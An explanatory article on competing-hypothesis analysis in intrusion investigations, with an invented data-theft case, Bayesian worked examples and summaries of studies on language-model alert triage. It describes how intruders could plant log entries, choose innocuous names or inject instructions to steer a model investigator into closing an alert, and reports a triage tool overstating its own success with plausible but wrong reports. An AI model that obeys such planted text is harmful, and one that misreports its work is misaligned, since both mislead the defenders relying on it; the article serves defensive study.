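# How attackers exploit competing-hypothesis analysis in intrusion investigations

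## How competing explanations are weighed in an intrusion investigation

In competing-hypothesis analysis, an investigator writes down several explanations for the same facts, checks each fact against each explanation, and keeps the explanation that the facts contradict least. The best-known form is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed in the 1970s for intelligence analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Computer-security teams later adopted it to decide whether odd activity on a network is an intrusion or something harmless. Investigators often have language models follow the same procedure when reading security data.

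Unlike a patient's symptoms, the traces of an intrusion may include some that the intruder chose to mislead the investigator. This can defeat the procedure in two ways. The true intrusion may never be listed as a possible explanation, in which case even careful comparison will not find it. Or planted artifacts may make an innocent explanation look best. Planted artifacts are log entries, files, names or records that the attacker creates or shapes so that an investigator will misread them.

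### Alerts, logs and who can write them

A log is a file in which a program records certain kinds of events, such as a user signing in, a job starting or a connection opening. A bulletin from NIST, the US standards institute, carried by the mailing list Information Security News, lists the main sources of security-related entries: security software such as antivirus programs and firewalls, the operating systems of servers, workstations and network equipment, and ordinary applications. An alert is a notice from a security program that recorded activity fits a pattern often associated with an attack. Alert triage is deciding which alerts to close and which to send to a human analyst.

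A Packt textbook restates NIST's distinction between an event, which is any observable occurrence in a system or network, and an incident, which has negative consequences. An alert establishes only that an event occurred. Investigators then have to determine what the event was, mostly from logs.

Programs write the logs, but much of the content comes from the people who use those programs. Whoever creates a file or a scheduled job chooses its name, which the log records as typed. Anyone with administrator rights on a machine, including an intruder who has obtained them, can usually edit or delete the logs stored there. Sending a copy of each line to a separate machine makes later changes harder, but it does not correct a line that was misleading when the program wrote it. Investigators also rely on records that employees write by hand, such as change tickets, which announce planned work on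 a system.

SecurityWeek's *Why Hackers Love Logs* describes log tampering as an almost inevitable part of a compromise. Stirparo's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH part 1)* (2017) recommends ACH to security analysts and starts from the premise that some of their information exists to mislead them.

### A transfer at 02:10

An invented case will serve as the running example. At 02:10 one night a service account, which is an account that programs use and people normally do not, reads the whole customer table on a company's database server and sends it to a storage service outside the company. A security program raises an alert. The investigators list three explanations:

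- Routine maintenance: a technician or a scheduled script copied the table as part of planned work.
- A misconfigured backup: the nightly backup ran with a wrong setting and sent its copy to the wrong place.
- Commodity malware: malicious software that criminals spread widely, with no particular victim in view, reached the server and stole the data.

All three explanations are wrong. An intruder signed in with credentials stolen from a software vendor that supports the server, used that access to take over the service account, and copied the table. The investigators do not know this, and their list does not include it as a possibility.

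### Heuer's procedure, step by step

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects Heuer's work on how analysts reason, and its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out the procedure in eight steps. He wrote it to counter what decision analysts call satisficing, in which an analyst picks the answer that seems most likely, finds that the evidence fits, and stops, even though most of that evidence would fit other answers just as well.

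Step 1 is to list the hypotheses. Heuer wants a group of people with different backgrounds to suggest every possibility, however remote, before anyone judges how likely it is. The group then screens the list, dropping hypotheses that are disproved by positive evidence but keeping those that are unproven because no evidence supports them yet. His example of an unproven hypothesis that analysts drop too early is that an opponent is deceiving them. He sets no correct number of hypotheses but thinks that more than seven become unmanageable. Those that remain form the hypothesis set, which the investigators then compare.

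Step 2 is to list the evidence, including assumptions and things that are missing. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what evidence should be present if it were true, and what should be absent. The investigators of the 02:10 transfer write down six items, the last three of which are things that somebody looked for and did not find. A vendor's support account signed in to the server at 01:52, as it does about one night in five. The service account gave the correct password at the first attempt. The data went to a storage address that the company had never used. No change ticket covers that night. The backup program's log shows no job at 02:10. A malware scan of the server found nothing.

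In Step 3 the analyst draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then takes one item of evidence at a time and asks how well it agrees with each hypothesis. Heuer does not prescribe a notation. The matrix below uses C for consistent, I for inconsistent and II for very inconsistent, as does a program that Heuer helped a team at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) build.

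| Evidence | Routine maintenance | Misconfigured backup | Commodity malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's support account signed in at 01:52 | C | C | C |
| Correct password at the first attempt | C | C | I |
| Storage address never used before | II | C | C |
| No change ticket | I | C | C |
| No job at 02:10 in the backup log | C | I | C |
| Malware scan finds nothing | C | C | I |
| **Inconsistency score** | **3** | **1** | **2** |

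In the same step, the analyst assesses the diagnosticity of each item, which is how well it separates the hypotheses from one another. Heuer gives the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause one. His sample matrix, on whether Iraq would retaliate for the US bombing of its intelligence headquarters in 1993, includes a public statement by Saddam Hussein. Heuer rates the statement as consistent with every hypothesis, since Saddam might have said the same thing whatever he intended. Likewise, in an intrusion investigation, evidence that an adversary would produce under every hypothesis does not help the analyst choose between them.

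In step 4, analysts refine the matrix. They reword hypotheses, add or merge them where the evidence warrants it, and move items without diagnostic value to a separate list. In the example, they move the vendor's sign-in to that list because it is equally consistent with all three hypotheses, even though it is the only direct trace of the intruder. This follows the rules, because an item's diagnostic value depends on which hypotheses are listed, and nobody listed the one that the sign-in would have favoured.

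In Step 5 the analyst moves from the rows of the matrix to the columns and tries to disprove each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely. Evidence in favour counts for far less, because a lot of evidence will be consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. Each hypothesis gets an inconsistency score, which is the count, or weighted sum, of the items that contradict it. The misconfigured backup has the lowest score, so it ranks first. Heuer calls this a rough ranking and insists that the analyst make the decision rather than leave it to the matrix.

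Step 6 tests how much the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence. If the clean malware scan is worthless, say because the scanner was not running that night, the malware explanation loses one of the two marks against it and ties with the backup explanation. The same happens if the correct password turns out to prove little. These are the two items to recheck at the source.

In step 7, the analyst writes the report, which should give the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses and the reasons for rejecting the unsuccessful ones. Heuer warns that a reader may take "probably true" to mean anything from a 55 to an 85 percent chance. In step 8, the analyst lists future observations that would change the conclusion. For example, if the leading explanation is a misconfigured backup, the backup should send the table to the same address again the next night. If it does not, that explanation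 becomes less likely.

### Likelihood ratios and the odds form of Bayes' rule

The letters in the matrix stand in for probabilities. The likelihood ratio defines diagnosticity precisely. It is the probability of a piece of evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Evidence is diagnostic when this ratio is far above or below 1, and a ratio of 1 means that the evidence does not separate the two hypotheses.

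Bayes' rule in odds form shows what to do with the ratio. Write H1 and H2 for two hypotheses, E for the evidence, and P(E | H1) for the probability of E if H1 is true. Then

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)]

The left side is the odds between the hypotheses after the evidence is considered. On the right, the first bracket is the prior odds, before the evidence, and the second is the likelihood ratio. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick's account of research at the CIA, shortens this to R = PL, where R is the revised odds, P is the prior odds and L is the likelihood ratio. If a country is twice as likely to move troops to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, L is 2 and the report of the movement doubles the odds of war. The revised odds become the prior odds for the next item of evidence.

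Suppose the investigators could put a probability in each cell (the figures are as invented as the case).

| Evidence | Routine maintenance | Misconfigured backup | Commodity malware | Ratio, backup to malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's sign-in at 01:52 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Correct password at the first attempt | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Storage address never used before | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1/2 |
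| No change ticket | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| No job in the backup log | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1/3 |
| Malware scan finds nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives 1.5, so the evidence favours the misconfigured backup over malware, but only by three to two. If misconfigured backups were twice as common as malware in the company's past cases, the prior odds are 2 and the revised odds are 3. If malware was twice as common, the prior odds are 0.5 and the revised odds are 0.75, which makes malware the more likely explanation even though the table is the same.

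An analyst's conclusion can depend on whether they ask how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence, or how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, repeat an example from Frank Stech and Christopher Elsaesser, two researchers at the MITRE Corporation, about krypton gas detected in a Middle Eastern country. An analyst who asks how likely uranium enrichment is, given krypton, may answer "very", because enrichment releases krypton. An analyst who asks how likely krypton would be without enrichment has to look for other sources, and will find that oil companies use the gas to test pipelines for leaks. Pope and Jøsang hold that Heuer's description is general enough to allow either question. That seems slightly unfair, because in Step 3, where he suggests replacing the marks with numbers, Heuer has the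 analyst ask how probable the item would be if the hypothesis were true, which is the question that Bayes' rule needs. But he asks it only there, and most users of the method work with the word "consistent", which allows either question.

### How the matrix approximates Bayes' rule

In logarithmic form, Bayes' rule says that the log of the revised odds is the log of the prior odds plus the log of each likelihood ratio. An inconsistency score is a crude version of this sum. It leaves out the prior odds, replaces the log-probability in each cell with 0, −1 or −2, and adds up the column.

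*ACH0* (Heuer, Good and colleagues, 2004) describes two ways of scoring hypotheses in the PARC program. The first counts an I (inconsistent) as 1 and a II (very inconsistent) as 2, doubling these values for evidence of high weight and halving them for evidence of low weight. The second multiplies factors of 0.85 for each I and 0.85 squared, about 0.72, for each II, then scales the results to sum to 1. High and low weights double and halve the exponents, so a hypothesis with a count of S in the first method scores 0.85 to the power S in the second, before scaling. The two methods therefore rank hypotheses identically, and the second method's percentages add no information to the counts.

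Matrix scores can look like probabilities. With equal priors, the probabilities in the table above give the misconfigured backup 58 percent, malware 38 percent and maintenance 4 percent. The multiplying method, applied to the letter ratings in the matrix, gives 39, 33 and 28 percent. The order is right, but the figure for maintenance is too high. Data from planned work would almost never go to an unknown outside address, yet the strongest mark against an explanation, at ordinary weight, lowers its score by little more than a quarter. Heuer and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are no substitute for detailed probabilities.

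The score leaves out some information. The unknown storage address gets a C under both backup and malware, so the score doesn't reflect that the address is twice as probable under malware. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), which reports an experiment that found no gain in accuracy from ACH, gives a starker example on a scale from −2 to 2. One hypothesis has four items strongly in its favour and one strongly against, and scores −2. Another has one item mildly in favour, one mildly against and three neutral, and scores −1. The second hypothesis wins because the score counts only the evidence against each hypothesis.

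Another weakness of ACH, according to Mandel and colleagues, is that it does not make analysts consider each explanation's prior, meaning how common it is to begin with. *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues, 2005) addresses this by redrawing the matrix as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from hypotheses to evidence and each arrow carries probabilities. One item of evidence in the paper has a probability of 0.7 if a hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 70. The network also requires priors. Pope and Jøsang recommend equal priors for events that happen only once and observed frequencies for events that recur. Nightly transfers and backup faults recur, so a company that keeps records of its closed alerts can use them to estimate priors, provided that it closed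 the alerts correctly.

Adding up a column is valid only if the items are independent of one another given the hypothesis. Suppose that the kinds of malware that steal passwords also tend to escape the scanner. Then an investigator who has already counted the correct password learns nothing from the clean scan. The scan's ratio falls from 3 to 1 and the total from 1.5 to 0.5, so the evidence favours malware by two to one. Valtorta and colleagues point out that a network with only two layers, such as a plain matrix, cannot represent such links between items, and they consider this especially serious for rumours and deception. If one intruder plants several artifacts, the matrix counts each as independent evidence even though they share a cause.

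The wording of a hypothesis also affects the likelihood ratios. Zlotnick imagines a large country that threatens a small neighbour for weeks and then sends troops to the border. By then, analysts who doubt an invasion take "no invasion" to mean "heavy pressure short of invasion" rather than "nothing will happen". Troops at the border are almost as likely under that reading as under an invasion, so the ratio falls to about 1 and the most alarming news of the crisis barely changes the analysts' odds. Investigators can broaden "routine maintenance" in the same way. Once they take it to include unplanned work by a technician who forgot the ticket, the missing ticket no longer counts against it.

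The multiplying method also assumes that exactly one of the listed hypotheses is true. Heuer and colleagues say in a footnote that the scaling step is not valid if hypotheses are missing. In the 02:10 case, the three percentages sum to 100 even though a hypothesis is missing.

### False claims and injected instructions

A planted artifact may affect an investigation through a false claim or an injected instruction, and discussions of language models in security often conflate the two. A false claim, such as a record of maintenance that never took place, misleads any reader who believes it, human or machine. An injected instruction is text that an attacker places in the data as a command to a language model, for instance to close the alert. A human analyst who found it in a log would be suspicious and would be unlikely to obey it.

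Intelligence services dealt with false claims long before language models existed. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, recall the informant code-named Curveball, who falsely said he had worked as a chemical engineer for Iraq's biological weapons program. His account was a significant part of the evidence behind the 2003 invasion. The analysts believed him and reasoned from his claims, though he gave them no orders.

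Attacks on competing-hypothesis analysis itself work through false claims, which need a different defence from injected instructions. A model that never follows instructions in the data it reads would be safe from injected instructions, but it would still have to rely on the logs for evidence. Discounting whatever looks unreliable is not enough either, because, as Zlotnick observed, an analyst's opinion of a report's accuracy depends on what the analyst already believes. Analysts who thought the Soviet Union would not be so foolish as to ship missiles to Cuba found it hard to believe refugees who claimed to have seen them. Similarly, an investigator who already leans towards the misconfigured-backup explanation will be tempted to blame a logging fault for the job missing from the backup log.

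### Where an attacker can act

The first weakness an attacker can exploit is the list of explanations that investigators consider. In the 02:10 case, the investigators thought of three familiar explanations and stopped there, which left the intruder off the list even though the intruder did nothing to avoid it. An attacker can make this more likely by acting in ways that suggest familiar explanations.

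An intruder may also be able to falsify the evidence. The only evidence against the misconfigured backup explanation is that the job is missing from the backup log, and the intruder has a foothold on the server that stores this log. One false entry would bring the explanation's score to zero. The unknown storage address may be harder to falsify, because network equipment that the intruder does not control may also have recorded the outgoing connection. How much an item should count therefore depends partly on who could have written it, but the basic score does not reflect this.

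Scoring makes the attacker's task easier because an explanation can rank first without being true or even plausible. The ranking depends on contradictions, so an innocent explanation can win with little support if little evidence contradicts it. Artifacts that contradict the true explanation can also lower its rank, even when investigators have listed it.

In the last step, the report goes to someone who did not do the analysis, perhaps a manager or a busy senior analyst. It contains the verdict "misconfigured backup", the completed matrix, and the reasons for rejecting two alternatives. Heuer valued the matrix as an audit trail that lets colleagues find exactly where they disagree. In this case every cell can pass such a check, even though the matrix has no column for an intruder and the vendor's sign-in is on the separate list of items without diagnostic value.

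## How language models investigate alerts and where they err

A model investigator is a language model that reads security data and reaches or proposes a verdict on an alert. It usually works inside a program that runs searches for it and returns the results, so it receives only a small part of the logs. That part depends on the alert, the searches the model requests, and the limits the program's designers set.

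### One alert, from its text to a verdict

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes such a program in enough detail to follow an alert through it. The alert concerns a web server and consists of the words "Suspicious behaviour". The program first runs a fixed query over the records of Suricata, which monitors network traffic and raises alerts of its own. The query returns the number of events and the most frequent alert types and network addresses.

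The program then calls the same language model three times, with different instructions. In the first call, the model plans the search. It can pick up to four ready-made queries and write one of its own, and it must supply keywords for a text search of the sign-in and system logs. The program runs the plan and returns at most five rows per query. In the second call, the model summarizes the results. In the third, it receives only the summary and outputs "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", or requests one more round of searching.

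In the sample output, the text search finds 286 failed sign-ins, all for the user daryl and all from 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses for itself. The model's verdict is "malicious" with a confidence of 0.9, based mainly on the 286 failures, and its output recommends resetting daryl's password. An attack was under way, but a script on the server that kept trying an old password could leave similar entries, and the published excerpts of the summary and verdict do not mention this possibility. The instructions for the first call list four kinds of attack behaviour to look for, such as password guessing and scanning, but no innocent activity.

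Eilertsen and colleagues invented the alert but took the logs from a public dataset. They used logs from one half-hour during an attack on the server and another with no attack. Four models investigated each half-hour 100 times. The table shows how often each model gave each verdict.

| Model | Attack: malicious | Attack: benign | Attack: uncertain | No attack: malicious | No attack: benign | No attack: uncertain |
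|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 89 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 52 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 85 | 14 |

The searches clearly mattered, because none of the models ever called the attack malicious when they had only the alert and the opening overview. Gemma called it benign every time and Qwen did so 35 times, while the other two were almost always uncertain. However, 100 runs over the same half-hour mostly measure how consistent a model is. They are weak evidence of how it would handle a different attack, and Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single scenario.

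### Asking the same model for alternatives

A designer can instruct the model to list several explanations, or to complete an ACH matrix, before giving a verdict. For the 02:10 transfer, the model might list the same three explanations as the human investigators, mark the same six items against each, and name the misconfigured backup as the most likely explanation.

The matrix would look the same, but Heuer's procedure relies on several people with different views, while here one model lists the explanations, fills all 18 cells and evaluates the result. The model generates each part from the text before it, so its 18 marks are not independent judgments. If it interpreted the transfer as a backup when it read the alert, that interpretation can influence which explanations it lists, which logs it searches and how it marks an ambiguous item.

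The rows have a similar problem. If the model never searches for sign-ins by other accounts, the matrix will have no row for the vendor's sign-in at 01:52, and nothing in the finished matrix will show the gap. A human team may also overlook that sign-in. Some of the text the model reads alongside its instructions comes from the intruder, and the model uses it both to write the list and to fill the cells.

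No published experiment appears to have tested whether an ACH matrix improves a model's verdicts on security alerts. Such a test would give one model the same alerts with and without the matrix, keep the searches and the rule for closing alerts the same, and count both missed attacks and false alarms. Mandel and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from ACH, but they tested human analysts, so their result may not apply to models.

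The closest evidence is on models that review their own decisions. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues replayed four days of recorded company logs and gave a model 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. For each alert, the model had to search the logs and decide whether to close the alert or send it to an analyst. The researchers compared five ways of organising the work, from a single pass with a few searches to repeated investigations with a majority vote. All five missed at least 40.4 percent of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2 percent.

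Two of the five made the model check its decision before finishing. In one, the model criticised and revised its own answer, which corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. In the other, it wrote and answered checking questions, which corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 right ones wrong. According to Tsegai and colleagues, the model often reinterpreted evidence it already had instead of finding more. Asking for alternative explanations could fail in the same way, though it might do better than a general request to check.

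The model also gave too much weight to searches that found nothing. When its searches for surrounding activity returned no records, four of the five approaches closed at least 88 percent of the attack alerts. A likelihood ratio shows why that is unsafe. Suppose a search finds nothing in 95 percent of harmless cases, and also in 60 percent of attacks because the model searched the wrong hour or the log lacked the entry. The ratio is then 0.95 to 0.6, or about 1.6. Harmless alerts outnumbered attack alerts by about 4.5 to 1 in this sample, so an empty search would raise the odds that an alert is harmless to about 7.2 to 1, leaving a 12 percent chance of an attack. An intruder who deletes log entries makes empty searches more common during attacks, which weakens them as evidence that an alert is harmless.

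Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which splits the work among several instances of a model. One proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third, the judge, weighs both against the evidence and can order more searches. The judge needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 percent for the other five approaches. The judge corrected 31 wrong proposals and overturned no correct ones.

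This suggests that a separate challenger may help, but AIDA also changed the number of rounds and the standard for closing an alert, so the challenger may not account for most of the improvement. The challenger argues against one proposed decision and does not compare a list of explanations. It also reads the same logs as the other instances, so a planted artifact would reach all of them.

The sample was also unusually easy to sort. All but five of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for web-server errors, and neither rule had fired on anything harmless. Someone who knew this could have caught 98 percent of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA, by sending every alert from those two rules to an analyst. The models did not know this, so their mistakes still count. But most of the attack alerts came from noisy scans of a website, so AIDA's score is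 weak evidence of how well it would detect a quiet theft with a valid password.

### Suspicion based on names

AuditBench, a test of how well models read the detailed logs that operating systems keep, points to the opposite error. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues describe it in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (June 2026). It has 51 scenarios. The researchers recorded 25 on their own virtual machines and took the other 26 from a large dataset released by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The four tasks are deciding whether an alert reflects a real attack, and finding signs of persistence (ways to keep access to a machine), lateral movement (moving from one machine to another) and exfiltration (taking data out). The five models tested were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

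On the alert task with the DARPA logs, all five models flagged all five attacks, but they also flagged harmless material. The program divided the logs into pieces of 400 lines, 145 of which were harmless. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each flagged 12 of the harmless pieces, Llama flagged 24, and the two Gemini models flagged 115 and 116. The models did well at finding exfiltration but poorly at finding lateral movement. Of the 19 instances of lateral movement in the DARPA logs, the best model found seven and GPT-5 found one. A model that raises false alarms on one task can therefore still miss most of the attacks on another.

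Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised. In 18 of them, the written reasoning relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or scheduled tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, cited the name of a harmless scheduled task, "clear_logs", as the most damning evidence. The sequence of events also appeared in the reasoning in 17 of the 19 cases. The researchers concede that even a human might need outside context to decide four of the cases, including one where somebody had disabled system integrity checks.

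These explanations suggest that the names caused the verdicts but do not prove it, because a model's stated reason may not be what determined its answer. Renaming the task and rerunning the model on the otherwise unchanged logs would test this directly. If names do have this much influence, an intruder could try to sway the verdict by choosing them. AuditBench shows that an alarming name can accompany a false alarm. It does not test whether a dull name can hide an attack, and it states that it includes no attacks designed to evade language models.

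### Longer investigations

Triage ends with one decision, but a full investigation takes a series of searches, each depending on what the last one found. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests models on such investigations with 589 questions about eight simulated attacks on a fictional company, whose logs fill 57 database tables. For each question, the model receives an alert and some related details, and must find a fact several steps away, such as an account's identifier. It has to work out how the tables are organised and write its own queries. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer that contains some of the intermediate facts earns partial credit.

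The best model, o4-mini, averaged 0.368. Newer models would probably score higher, but two findings are about method. When Wu and colleagues removed the tables of existing alerts, to imitate an attack that no detector had noticed, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. The model had been relying partly on what other security software had already flagged. The researchers also let models retry failed questions up to three times. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.563 whether it criticised its failed attempt first or just tried again, though criticism helped the two smaller models a little. Both versions used information about which answers were wrong, which nobody has during a real investigation.

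*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIABench, which has 25 longer investigations with 229 questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of 11 models, correctly answered an average of 82 percent of the questions in each investigation, but got every question right in only eight of the 25. Both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 failed mainly because later questions depended on an earlier one that the model had got wrong. Weaker models also settled on obvious keywords and did not explore other lines of inquiry.

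The wording of a question can give the model a hypothesis before it reads any evidence. For example, the training exercises behind SIABench asked which address was responsible for a port scan, an attempt to find the open services on a machine. Jajodia and colleagues rewrote this question to ask first whether there was any evidence of a scan. In daily work, an alert title like "possible data theft" or a ticket that calls the activity a backup creates the same problem.

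A long investigation also produces a long written account, which may be convincing but wrong. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SherAgent*, audited a model-based tool in the security centre of a large internet company. The tool reported a high success rate for its own investigations, but the manual audit put the rate at 64.7 percent, mainly because the model had written plausible reports that were factually wrong. They also found that missing log data was one of the main causes of failed investigations, which is another reason to distrust an empty search. Anand and colleagues found that a model's explanations were fairly accurate, but their finding covers only cases in which the model had correctly identified an attack.

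None of this work measures what happens when somebody plants false evidence. Jajodia and colleagues assume the artifacts are intact, and Eilertsen and colleagues leave manipulation of the model to future research.

### Why some models over-report attacks and others close them

Anand and colleagues found models that were too suspicious, while Tsegai and colleagues found models that closed at least two in five attack alerts. The models had different tasks in the two tests. In AuditBench, the program supplies the relevant stretch of log and the model reads all of it, so the model never runs a search that finds nothing. The models in the other study started from a single alert and had to find the rest of the evidence.

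Results on SIABench's separate set of 135 triage alerts fit this explanation. Each alert comes with a file of the network traffic around it. On the larger of the set's two groups, which has 50 real attacks and 50 harmless alerts, GPT-5 missed two attacks and raised no false alarms. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini wrongly treated 18 of the harmless alerts as attacks. However, the studies used different models and attacks, so the comparison cannot establish that searching causes missed attacks.

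AuditBench's scoring also makes a model that flags too readily look better than it is. On the alert task, a model gets credit for finding an attack if it flags any piece of that scenario, even a harmless one. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 80 percent of the harmless pieces. If it flagged pieces independently at that rate, it would flag at least one piece of a harmless five-piece scenario more than 99.9 percent of the time. Its perfect record on the five attacks is therefore almost no evidence that it can detect attacks, because it is about as likely to raise an alarm without an attack as with one (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

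Changing the prompt can make a model more or less accurate. Anand and colleagues wrote a second set of instructions that defined terms more precisely and listed common false alarms to ignore. On exfiltration, these instructions raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.12 to 0.62. On the alert task, they helped Llama but made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse. The researchers had refined the prompts using false alarms from some of the same scenarios, so part of the gain may not carry over to new logs.

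Errors also depend on the threshold for closing an alert. AuditBench's models rate activity as low, medium or high suspicion, and the main results count only "high" as an alarm. Counting "medium" as well mostly added false alarms without finding more attacks. In the study by Eilertsen and colleagues, the treatment of "uncertain" verdicts makes a large difference. Based on the verdicts in the table above, a company that closes only the alerts a model calls benign would close the real attack in 7 of 400 runs and send 174 of the 400 harmless runs to an analyst. If it closes everything the model does not call malicious, it would close the attack in 30 runs and send only 2 harmless runs to an analyst.

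## When the true intrusion is missing from the list

When investigators compare a fixed list of explanations, one nearly always comes out ahead, and a rule for closing alerts acts on that one. Its column in the matrix has the fewest marks against it, but may still have many. Percentages have the same problem, since they sum to 100 whether or not the list contains the true explanation.

### A poor explanation at 96 percent

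Suppose the investigators of the 02:10 transfer go back to the vendor's sign-in and discover that the vendor's session started the copying. They now have to explain why that session sent the whole customer table to an address the company had never used. They estimate how probable this finding, on its own, would be under each explanation. The new figures, again invented, replace those in the earlier table.

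| Explanation | Likelihood of the finding | Prior, three listed | Result | Prior, four listed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine maintenance | 0.02 | 0.5 | 96% | 0.475 | 27% |
| Misconfigured backup | 0.001 | 0.3 | 3% | 0.285 | 1% |
| Commodity malware | 0.0005 | 0.2 | 1% | 0.19 | 0.3% |
| Intruder with the vendor's stolen credentials | 0.5 | not listed | | 0.05 | 72% |

Multiplying prior by likelihood for each of the three explanations gives 0.01 for maintenance, 0.0003 for the backup and 0.0001 for malware. These sum to 0.0104, and 0.01 divided by 0.0104 is 96 percent. Maintenance scores this highly, even though the finding had only a 2 percent chance under it, because the finding was far less likely under the other two. If all three likelihoods were a thousand times smaller, the percentages would be the same. The 96 percent is the probability of maintenance if one of the three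 explanations is true, and the calculation doesn't test whether one of them is.

Adding the intruder with a prior of 0.05 means scaling the other priors by 0.95 so that they all sum to 1. The intruder's product is 0.025 and the other three total 0.00988, so the intruder's probability is 72 percent. Maintenance is still 33 times as probable as the backup. The investigators had compared the three listed explanations correctly, and their only mistake was leaving out the intruder.

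The omission matters more when the prior is higher. If intrusions of this kind had a prior of 1 percent, the posterior probability of an intruder would be about 33 percent. With a prior of 0.1 percent, it would be about 5 percent. Even 5 percent may be too much to ignore when the whole customer table has left the company.

### Checking the fit of the whole list

The figure of 0.0104 was a warning to the investigators. Anyone who believed the list was complete would have expected this finding in only about one case in a hundred. An absolute-fit check examines that figure, or the individual likelihoods, before the division hides it.

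A low probability is not enough reason to suspect that the right explanation is missing, however, because detailed evidence is improbable under any explanation. If a transfer is equally likely to start at any moment of the day, the chance that it starts at a particular second is 1 in 86,400. Adding such details pushes the combined probability towards zero even when the right explanation is on the list. A useful check is therefore to compare the evidence with genuine cases of the leading explanation. If 10 of 500 past maintenance transfers looked at least as odd as this one, a company that investigates every transfer this odd would investigate about 2 percent of its genuine maintenance transfers, or about 20 a year if it has 1,000.

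Such a check can detect evidence that fits every listed explanation badly, but it misses an omission when a wrong explanation fits well. If the intrusion had looked like an ordinary backup, and the evidence had a likelihood of 0.6 under that explanation, the list would have passed the check. A bad fit also doesn't identify the missing explanation, and it may instead result from a wrongly estimated likelihood or a faulty log.

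The basic matrix has no such check. An item that contradicts every explanation equally adds the same mark to each column and does not change the ranking. Like the vendor's sign-in, it would go to the separate list in step 4, even though it may be the best sign that the hypothesis set is incomplete. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* has the analyst ask at the same step whether any hypotheses need adding, but the inconsistency scores don't indicate when to do so.

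In *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, Pope, Jøsang and McAnally present a version of ACH that requires exactly one hypothesis on the list to be true. It measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently the evidence supports or opposes each hypothesis. If the evidence conflicts strongly for more than one hypothesis, they suggest that the list may be inadequate or that the analyst may have misjudged how the evidence relates to the hypotheses.

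The measure can reveal conflicting evidence but may miss a list on which every explanation fits badly. Pope and colleagues define support as the difference between a hypothesis's probability given an item and its starting probability. An item that is equally improbable under every hypothesis changes none of these probabilities, so it counts neither for nor against any hypothesis. In the 02:10 case, the new finding raises the probability of maintenance from 50 to 96 percent and would count as strong support for it.

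### How the true explanation gets left out

Investigators usually start from the alert's wording, and people tend to stay close to the first idea or figure they are given, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. An alert that reads "unusual transfer by service account" prompts explanations of what the account did. Investigators who start there can easily assume that the account's usual programs, or the people who maintain them, were using it.

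Past cases also limit which explanations a team lists. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the availability heuristic, by which people judge an event to be likely if examples come easily to mind. It cites Robert Kates's 1962 finding that managers on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit on the losses they should worry about. A security team that has traced its last fifty unusual transfers to backup faults will think of backup faults first. Any intrusion that the team wrongly closed as a backup fault strengthens this tendency, because the team remembers it as another backup fault.

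A category can also be too coarse. Suppose the investigators replace "commodity malware" with "outside attack", which covers both malware and stolen credentials and has a prior of 0.24. No column is missing now. The likelihood of a broad category is the average of its members' likelihoods, weighted by how common each member is. Here it is about 0.10, which gives "outside attack" a posterior probability of 72 percent. But investigators who think only of malware when they fill in the cell will enter 0.0005, which lowers the posterior to about 1 percent. They may even reject the category because a malware scan found nothing. Grouping hypotheses for a first pass, as Heuer suggests when there are more than seven, carries this risk.

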